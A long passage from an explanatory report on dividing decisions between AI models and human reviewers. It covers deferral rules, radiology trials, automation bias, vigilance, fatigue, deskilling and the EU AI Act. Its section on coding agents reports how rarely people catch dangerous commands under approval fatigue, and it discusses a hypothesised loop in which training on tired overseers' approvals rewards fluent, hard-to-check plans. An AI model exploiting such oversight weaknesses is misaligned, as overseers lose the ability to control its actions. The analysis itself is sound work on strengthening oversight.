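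It is also dated, since none of its models is newer than mid-2023, and nobody seems to have repeated it with models from 2025 or 2026. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that participants mostly could not have learned when to trust the AI. The typical experiment had 30 trials, no practice and no information about which answers were right. The estimated synergy was +0.30 where participants got both explanations from the AI and feedback on outcomes, and −0.31 where they got explanations without feedback. No experiment had varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies may explain this result. It is still a concern for fraud teams, whose analysts may wait weeks to learn whether they were right.

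Newer studies in medicine have mixed results. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and written cases leave out much of what a doctor learns from a patient. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned how good the AI was or begun deferring to it. Patient mortality did not change, and agreement between radiologist and AI can't show which of them was right.

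### Why whole cases may be better than advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with professional radiologists that helps explain the lack of synergy between people and AI. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information that the AI did not have. On average, the contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not.

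Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors in how the radiologists updated their beliefs. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated the predictions as statistically independent of what they had seen themselves. In a made-up example, disease and no disease are equally likely beforehand, the radiologist's own reading gives odds of 4 to 1 for disease, and the AI gives 9 to 1 against. If the AI has already used everything the radiologist noticed, the right probability of disease is 10%. A radiologist who treats the two as independent multiplies the odds and gets 4 to 9, or 31%. If the radiologist also gives the AI half its proper weight, the AI's odds shrink to 3 to 1 against (3 is the square root of 9). The result is then 4 to 3, or 57%, and the radiologist diagnoses a disease that is probably absent.

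A person who combines evidence this badly takes paid time and can make a good prediction worse. Agarwal and colleagues therefore concluded that, unless someone can correct these errors, the best design assigns cases either to people alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to people with AI assistance. They report the same two errors in an August 2026 version of their paper. A separate experiment on belief updating, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also found that people neglect the AI's advice.

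*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides the best experimental argument for deferral over advice. In its study of fact-checking, the best policy automated the cases on which the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Showing the prediction added a negligible benefit once the confident cases were automated, but this doesn't mean that companies should hide the model's score from reviewers. People also put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, which is another reason to automate those cases.

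Moehring described two possible remedies in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. One is to train people to combine probabilities, which he called hard. The other is to train AI on the information people overlook, so that its errors are less like theirs. Such a model might be less accurate alone but more useful to a reviewer.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

A routing rule can also decide how many people look at a case. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to that procedure or to one in which an AI's risk score set the number of readers. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the AI procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10, with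 about a tenth at each score. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The readers saw the score from the start, and for scores of 8 and above they could turn on marks over suspicious areas after their own reading. They also had instructions to recall the riskiest 1% for further tests, except for obvious false alarms.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
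|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have harmed the patient. Interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, are a better check on what the readers missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported these final results. The trial's main aim was to show that the AI-supported rate was at most 20% above the standard one. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence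 interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its aim. It did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, although Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reported a 12% reduction without that interval. (The headline has the direction wrong as well.)

MASAI demonstrates what Vaccaro and colleagues call augmentation. It compares people with AI to people without it, and has no group in which the AI decided alone. Because a radiologist read every mammogram, the trial tests a way to allocate human attention. It doesn't support a company's choice to let its model settle 92% of cases without human review. A model-only group might well have been competitive. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that in a separate Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower, AI alone was on par with double reading.

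MASAI also tested the score, the marks and the instruction about the riskiest 1% together, so any of them could have produced the extra detections. To isolate the effect of routing, a trial would need a group in which the same number of second readings went to examinations chosen at random. The trial used 16 radiologists, one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and, as Sánchez notes, it did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. It is still much better evidence than a laboratory experiment with crowdworkers, because the patients were real and the researchers followed them for two years.

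### Why calibration is not enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that good confidence figures don't guarantee a good combination. The paper assumes a yes-or-no question, two or more decision-makers who each give a calibrated probability, and a fixed rule that turns those probabilities alone into a single answer. It calls a rule reliable if the rule is at least as accurate as the worst decision-maker in every possible setting. It proves that every reliable rule always follows the same decision-maker, except where another is completely certain.

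Deferring below a confidence threshold is such a rule, and it isn't reliable. Suppose that a model and an analyst judge these 200 payments:

| Payments | Model's probability of fraud | Analyst's probability of fraud | Actual frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 |

The model and the analyst are both calibrated. The model gives 100 payments a 0.9 probability of fraud, and 90 of them are fraudulent. It gives the other 100 a probability of 0.2, and 20 of them are fraudulent. The same is true of the analyst. Each alone is right on 170 of the 200 payments, or 85%. Suppose the model decides when it is at least 85% confident and defers the rest to the analyst. It keeps the 100 payments it rates at 0.9 and gets 90 right. On the other 100, the analyst wrongly blocks ten legitimate payments and misses all 20 frauds, leaving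 70 right. Together they get 160 right, or 80%, which is worse than either alone. Averaging their probabilities also gives 80%.

The threshold fails because a probability that is right on average can be wrong in the cases where the other party disagrees. Nine in ten of the cases the model scores at 0.9 are frauds, but none of those that the analyst scores at 0.2 are. The proof extends this to any rule that doesn't always follow the same party. Such a rule must sometimes overrule each of them, and Peng and colleagues construct a setting in which it does so in the wrong cases.

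The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that threshold rules often fail. It does show that a guarantee needs some further basis, and past decisions with known outcomes are the most practical one. In the example, such records would show that every payment on which the analyst and the model disagree is legitimate, and a rule that approves those payments is right on 180 of the 200. Learning to defer relies on joint records of this kind, although its rule can't use the analyst's answer to the current case. Independent errors would also help, as they do when a jury votes, but nobody can guarantee that a person and a model using the same information will err independently.

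The remaining exception is complete certainty, where one party decides everything and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. Peng and colleagues' proof requires strict certainty, so a reviewer who feels sure but is right 95% of the time doesn't qualify.

Nalisnick and colleagues found a related limit on merging two answers into one. They assume that the person and the model are each calibrated for some grouping of cases, and that the person gives only an answer. An analyst who says "fraud" may be 55% sure or 99% sure, and a method that receives only the word can't recover how sure the analyst was. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the merged prediction loses the person's calibration even when it keeps the model's. One common method, which multiplies the model's probabilities by rates from the person's past errors, also counts shared evidence twice, much as the radiologists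 did. When Nalisnick and colleagues applied this method to photographs that 145 people had classified, the best-calibrated model never produced the best merged prediction. But better calibration of the model did improve the merged prediction when a simulated person saw only patients' details and the model saw only images of their skin.

Collecting several independent human answers to each case would restore some of the lost information, as would taking the person's confidence into account when training the model. When the person has information that the model lacks, routing is harder but merging is more worthwhile.

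### What changes when the model improves

A division of work that was right for one model can be wrong for its successor. In the suspected account takeover from the previous section, a $4 review avoided $10 of expected errors. If a new model is right 88% of the time instead of 80%, and the reviewer is still right 90% of the time, the same review avoids only $2, so the company loses money on every such deferral. Old thresholds are also unsafe because the new model may attach different confidence figures to the same cases.

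The pooled experiments suggest that the change can be abrupt. Combinations gained 0.46 where people were better than the model and lost 0.54 where the model was better. These figures compare different experiments, so they don't prove that any one team would go from gain to loss as the model overtook the person. More directly, improving the AI made the team perform worse in a user study by Bansal and colleagues (cited by Nalisnick and colleagues). One plausible reason is that people who have learned where an old model fails keep distrusting the new one in the same places.

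The company therefore has to estimate the division again with each new model. Wu and colleagues propose a method that updates its estimate of each decision-maker after every result, while keeping each one's long-run share of the work near a set target. A decision-maker with a share above zero keeps receiving cases, and its results keep updating the estimate. The basic version assumes that the right answer arrives immediately. Wu and colleagues say that it can be extended to delayed answers, but the company never finds out whether a payment it blocked was fraud.

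### The case for and against a permanent human share

The strongest reason to think that people should always handle some cases is that they can have information the model lacks. Even a very good model of the payment record can't provide what the analyst learns by phoning the customer, and in the radiology experiment contextual information helped when AI predictions did not. Companies also need human decisions to work out how to divide future cases. A company that stops collecting them can no longer tell whether its reviewers would have done better.

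But some human advantages are temporary. Once someone writes down the contextual information, a model can use it too. If the model then becomes at least as accurate on every kind of case, Wu and colleagues' result is that it should get every case unless a human share is required. A fixed human quota would then be expensive. Suppose a new model is right on 97% of the 80 payments an hour that now go to reviewers, who are right on 90%. Keeping the reviewers would cause 5.6 extra errors an hour, costing $560, and the reviews would cost another $320. Choosing carefully which cases go to reviewers can reduce the loss but can't turn it into a gain.

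The argument from evidence doesn't require people to make the final decision. Reviewers could judge ten randomly chosen payments an hour without seeing the model's answer, while the model's decision stands. This would cost $40 an hour and add no errors. If a reviewer is about 90% accurate, estimating that accuracy to within four percentage points takes about 216 payments with known outcomes, or about 22 hours for one reviewer. If account takeovers were 2% of payments, estimating accuracy on takeovers with the same precision would take more than 1,000 hours, so the sample would need a much larger share of takeovers than random selection would give.

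On balance, the evidence supports keeping a permanent programme of human judgments more than it supports permanently reserving a percentage of decisions for people. The exceptions are cases where the law or the person affected requires a human decision, and cases where a reviewer can find out something the model cannot.

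## How routing changes the people who review

A routing rule relies on an estimate of the reviewers' accuracy, but the way it divides the work can change that accuracy. Bainbridge explained why in a 1983 paper on automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual, but automation has removed the daily practice that built the skill. Physical skills lose their timing, and knowledge that people rarely use becomes harder to recall. An operator who hasn't been running the process also lacks a current picture of it. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on skills their operators had learned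 before automation, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Bainbridge's argument needs some adjusting for deferral. In the running example, 33 people used to decide 1,000 payments an hour, so each saw about 240 in an eight-hour day, of which about 19 were doubtful. Each of the ten remaining reviewers now decides 64 doubtful payments a day and no ordinary ones. They get more practice at hard cases but lose regular contact with ordinary payments, and Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. Her main warning better fits someone who supervises the other 920 decisions an hour, because that person may go for days without deciding anything.

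### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The reviewer already has an answer, so they stop looking for evidence against it. They may follow a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about two-thirds followed it, although the instruments showed that it was wrong.

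Professionals also follow wrong suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell much less among the most experienced, but it still dropped from 82% to 46%.

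Automation bias is especially harmful with deferral because the routing rule sends people the cases on which the model is least reliable. Suppose the reviewers see a recommendation with each of their 80 payments an hour, and 56 of the recommendations are right and 24 are wrong. Working alone, the reviewers would be right on 90% of both groups, or 72 payments. If seeing the recommendations raises their accuracy to 97% on the first group and lowers it to 60% on the second, they get about 69 right. The same bias would help if they saw all 1,000 payments and the recommendations were right on 950, because they would gain about 66 correct decisions and lose 15.

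Some reviewers, though, give the AI too little weight, as the radiologists did in the study by Agarwal and colleagues described in the previous section. A company therefore can't assume that its reviewers are too trusting, and has to measure separately how they respond to correct and incorrect recommendations.

### Falling vigilance and rare targets

People also miss more when they watch for a long time and little happens. Mackworth (1948) demonstrated this in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, a study prompted by radar operators who missed signals. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and had to report an occasional double step. They missed about one in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work and concluded that even a highly motivated person can't watch an uneventful display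 effectively for more than about half an hour. She added that making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The decline may matter less in skilled work with natural breaks. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial on nearly 1.2 million women. Two people read each batch of mammograms, and in half of the batches the second reader worked in a different order so that the two would not be tired when they read the same woman's mammograms. Cancer detection was practically the same either way. But the typical batch had only about 35 women, so readers may have finished before their attention faded.

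Rarity causes misses even in a short session. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools among other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. When "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, searchers learn from their results to stop looking sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report a find.

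Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that many of these misses were hasty key presses. When they let people correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped a set of mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of a breast clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but only 12% when they read the same set in a separate session. Hasty key presses are a less likely explanation for this difference.

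Fraud is common among the payments the model defers to people, so rarity is mainly a problem for reviewers who check the decisions the model makes itself. Suppose 1% of those decisions are wrong and the reviewers miss 30% of the errors. An audit of 1,000 decisions will find seven errors on average instead of ten, and the model will look better than it is. Errors become rarer as the model improves, so the audit may become less reliable even as the company starts to trust the model more.

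### Fatigue from a stream of hard cases

When reviewers decided every payment, the easy ones gave them short rests between the hard ones. A routing rule removes the easy ones, which probably makes the work more tiring, but most of the evidence is about how many cases people handle rather than how hard they are. In a 1997 experiment by Cowley and Gale, radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammograms. The experiment didn't vary the share of difficult images, so it supports limiting session length more than mixing in easy cases.

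*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, a routing method that takes human fatigue into account. Most learning-to-defer methods use only information about the current case. FALCON also uses the number of cases the person has already decided in the session. That number rises by one only when FALCON sends the person a case.

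The simulated person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy after *n* cases = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(*k* × (*n* − midpoint)))

*k* sets how steeply accuracy declines. In one of the example curves, the peak is 100%, the floor is 70% and *k* is 0.1. If the midpoint comes after 37.5 cases, accuracy is 85% at that point and about 73% after 60 cases.

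Every correct decision earns a reward of 1, whoever makes it, and training maximises the total over a session. A constraint keeps the person's share of cases between a lower and an upper limit. Zhang and colleagues, for example, set the limits at 55% and 65% to leave about 40% of cases with the model. During training, each limit has a penalty that grows while the system is breaking it, so the person's share settles between the two.

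Looking at the whole session changes which cases are worth deferring. Suppose an analyst is six percentage points more likely than the model to be right on a $100 payment, and a review costs $4. The comparative rule defers the payment, for an expected gain of $2. But if this review makes the analyst 0.1 points less accurate on each of the next 30 $100 payments, the extra errors will cost an expected $3, so the model should keep the payment. FALCON learns this trade-off from many simulated sessions.

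Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on everyday photographs, microscope slides and other images. Their score averages accuracy over every possible division of cases between person and model. On the everyday photographs, after training on one pattern of fatigue at a time, the scores were:

| Simulated person | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate throughout | 79.6 | 78.8 |
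| Normal fatigue | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.4 | 67.4 |

The advantage grows with fatigue, as expected if the method works for the reason given. On the other three sets of images, the advantage was between 0.9 and 1.5 points.

None of these experiments tested tired people. The program drew a simulated person's answers at random, with the accuracy given by the fatigue curve, so a method that tracks the number of cases had an advantage. The test that Zhang and colleagues headed "real-world human studies" was also a simulation, with Cowley and Gale's curve in place of their own. The simulated person is equally likely to err on every image and tires equally from every case, so the simulation can't show whether hard cases are more tiring. The person also never recovers during a session. FALCON shows how a company could use a fatigue curve, but the company would first have to measure that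 curve on its own reviewers.

### Loss of skill

Rest relieves fatigue, but it may not restore skills that people have lost through disuse. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

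The study was observational, with no randomisation of patients between the two periods and no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres also did many more examinations in the second period (1,382, including those with AI), so the doctors may have been busier. Detection with AI was 25.3%, below the earlier unaided rate. That would be odd if lost skill were the only cause, since randomised trials have generally found that such systems raise detection. A change in patients or workload probably explains some of the drop. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill, and they may instead have become used to waiting for the AI to highlight something.

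Some skills also fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, although many said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. This suggests that fraud analysts who rely on a score will still be able to use the software but may get worse at working out what a strange payment means.

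### Approving the actions of software agents

All of these effects could arise when people supervise AI agents, systems that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. A coding agent, for example, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user for permission before most such actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

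Users approve 97% of these permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through each tester's session, the researchers replaced one permission request with the text of a clearly dangerous command. They then compared the testers' answers with those of an automated classifier that judges each action:

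| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Falling vigilance and fatigue would produce this decline, but the low starting rate is more striking, because people missed about 83% of the commands before they had much time to get tired. Part of the explanation is probably that dangerous commands were rare, with one in a long series of safe ones, and that people had got into the habit of clicking "approve".

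Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. A model graded the severity, and the two groups may have differed in other ways because users chose their own mode. Both results still count against manual approval, and the true catch rate could be well above 13.6% without making it look effective.

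Many users had already stopped approving each action, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports from the same study that the longest unattended runs exceeded 40 minutes. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. They seem to have moved from approving actions (in the loop) to watching the agent work (on the loop). This avoids the stream of requests but relies on sustained attention, which Mackworth found people lack.

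Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and senior engineer at Amazon Security, criticised repeated human approval in an interview with The Register. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, quotes him as saying that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions will do a good job, then an okay job and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them with hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. He proposes keeping a named person responsible for whatever an agent does, giving the agent narrow permissions and recording all its actions. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA* explains that he objects to human checks at high speed, not to all human supervision. Hembree points out that Amazon sells services for running agents and would benefit if customers dropped the checks.

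But when Amazon's retail site had a series of outages, some of which the company linked to AI-assisted changes, it added human review. Junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change to code, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The two policies are less contradictory than they look, because a change to code is a larger unit than a single command and a senior engineer is better placed to judge it. The new rule still adds work at a company that had laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* (2026). If the senior engineers get more changes than they can read properly, they will face the same problem as the users who click "approve".

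### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) combine these findings into a general argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". To oversee an agent, a person needs to know the work, follow what the agent is doing and think critically about it. Using agents gives people fewer chances to do any of these, so they become less able to oversee the longer they do the job.

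Overseer fatigue may also create a feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to evaluate agents and to train later versions. A tired overseer approves plans that sound fluent and are easy to skim, so if training counts those approvals as successes, the next version may produce more such plans, which are even harder to scrutinise. This can happen without anyone wanting weaker oversight, because approved plans aren't always correct.

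Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but don't think these would solve the problem, because reading an explanation takes the same attention that overseers are losing, and the explanation can be wrong. They are least convinced that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary, because that depends on advances nobody has demonstrated.

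It is a position paper, and some steps in its argument are better supported than others. Experiments provide good evidence that people accept wrong advice and miss rare events. The evidence that using AI reduces people's abilities over time is weaker and includes self-reports and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. The practical advice is sounder than the slogan, because a company whose overseers catch few errors has a problem whether they lost the ability or never had it.

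### Fewer and weightier approvals

If people can't check every action well, they could check fewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Developers can relax the requirements as an agent proves reliable. This resembles the comparative rule, under which people review work where errors are serious and hard to undo.

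Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't show that they would catch more harmful actions, since they may be rejecting plans because they want something different rather than because they have found a danger.

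Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and one is dangerous. A person who has to approve all 100, and who catches dangerous actions at the testers' rate, has a 13.6% chance of stopping it. Now suppose a classifier picks ten actions for the person to examine, with a 90% chance of including the dangerous one. With more time for each action, the person might catch half of the dangerous ones they see, which would raise the overall chance to 45%. Using the classifier is better than having the person approve everything as long as the person catches more than about 15% of the dangerous actions they see.

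However, the other 90 actions go ahead without a human decision, and in the 10% of cases where the classifier misses the dangerous action, that action is among them. The person also knows less about what happened between approvals. Approving a plan has a similar weakness, because the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

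### Remedies and their evidence

Airports use seeded test cases because real threats are rare. Software inserts the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Screeners therefore see threats more often, and the airport can measure how many they catch. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) provides experimental support. Several attempts to reduce misses failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and the benefit lasted into later periods when targets were rare. People in these experiments missed rare targets mostly because they were more reluctant to report a target, not because they were less able to see one. Correcting this therefore also produces more false alarms, which a company has to pay for.

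The reviewers in the running example have time for a small testing programme. Adding four test cases an hour to the 80 real ones would raise their utilisation from 80% to 84%. In a 40-hour week, they would see 160 tests, enough to estimate a catch rate of about 80% to within six percentage points. Each reviewer would see only 16, which gives a margin of about 20 points, so one week's results are too imprecise for a manager to judge an individual. Making errors seem more common would take more tests. For a checker who sees one error in 100 decisions, it would take ten added cases with planted errors to raise the share of errors to 10%.

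Bainbridge objected that this sort of remedy, which artificially increases how often the computer appears to fail, will make the operator stop trusting it. Telling the reviewer immediately afterwards that a case was a test should reduce this problem, as long as the reviewer can separate planted errors from the model's own. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend planted errors for agents' overseers, warn that any such monitoring is also workplace surveillance and that reviewers may start aiming to do well on the measure.

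Another remedy is to make reviewers answer before they see the model's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people accepted less wrong advice when the design forced them to think first than when it simply explained the advice, but they liked the most effective designs least. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) found a different drawback in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first seems to make reviewers depend somewhat less on the model but become more attached to their own answers. This is a reasonable tradeoff for deferred cases, where the model is often wrong, but not for cases where the model is much better than the reviewer.

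Rotation limits how long anyone does the same task. EU aviation rules normally allow airport screeners to look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, which fits Mackworth's results. There is little evidence that rotation improves decisions in skilled office work, and the mammography trial suggests that short batches may already provide most of the benefit. Mitchell and colleagues also propose moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which would combine rotation with practice.

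Regular unaided work is the remedy closest to Bainbridge's own. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. If each fraud analyst spent half an hour a day on ordinary payments without seeing the score, they would decide 15 at two minutes each, which would use about 6% of the team's capacity. The randomly chosen payments that the previous section proposed for measuring reviewers' accuracy could also serve as practice. No study mentioned here shows how much unaided work is enough, so the company would have to check whether accuracy holds up. Practice matters even more if reviewers have to take over all cases when the model fails, which a later section covers.

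Hollnagel and Dekker are sceptical of such fixes in general. They extend Bainbridge's idea of irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to the standard remedies of training, procedures, design and further automation. Test cases and unaided work can backfire in this way because both lengthen the queue, and reviewers do worse work when hurried. The solution is to include the time these tasks take in the workload when deciding how many reviewers to employ.

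### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in deciding who gets a loan. (The company in the running example probably isn't covered, because the Act's entry on creditworthiness excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.) Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

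Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 14 also names automation bias. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the output, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to act on.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The EU or a member state can waive this requirement by law in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate, and governments particularly want to use the technology in those areas. Two checks are also less reliable than they seem if both people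 start from the same match score, which the section on redundancy discusses.

These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

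Ben Green, an American researcher on technology policy, argues that requirements of this kind can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies from around the world. In his view, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, for reasons like those in this section, and the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can adopt an algorithm too inaccurate or controversial to run alone and point to the human overseer as the safeguard. When the algorithm goes wrong, the blame can fall on a front-line worker rather than on the people who chose it.

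Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This process would be slower, and it could keep out systems that make fewer errors than the officials they replace. Article 14 is also still useful despite Green's criticism, because someone with the authority to stop a system can limit the damage once a failure is obvious.

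He seems right about automation bias, however. People can be aware of a bias and still give in to it, and Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. Seeded cases would supply the evidence Green asks for. If an agency's reviewers caught only 13.6% of serious errors, the same share of dangerous commands that the testers caught, the agency could hardly present them as a safeguard.

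## Reserve capacity among reviewers

Test cases, audits and unaided practice all take reviewers' time. If ten reviewers are busy 80% of the day, the other 20% is reserve capacity that keeps deferred cases from waiting. A manager may mistake it for spare time that these tasks could fill, or for a sign that the team is too large.

The ten reviewers can clear 100 cases an hour and only 80 arrive. If those came at even intervals and all took exactly six minutes, nobody would wait. In practice, four cases may arrive in one six-minute stretch and 13 in the next. Reviewers who are idle in the first stretch can't use that time for cases that arrive in the second, so a queue forms even though the team has enough capacity on average.

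### How waits grow with utilisation

The Erlang C formula, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges, gives the share of cases that have to wait. Let *λ* be the number of cases arriving per hour, *μ* the number one reviewer can finish per hour and *N* the number of reviewers. The load *a* = *λ*/*μ* is the number of reviewers the work would keep busy without a pause, and the utilisation is *ρ* = *a*/*N*. Then

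P(wait) = *B* / (*A* + *B*)

where *A* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*N*−1)/(*N*−1)! and *B* = (*a*^*N*/*N*!) / (1 − *ρ*)

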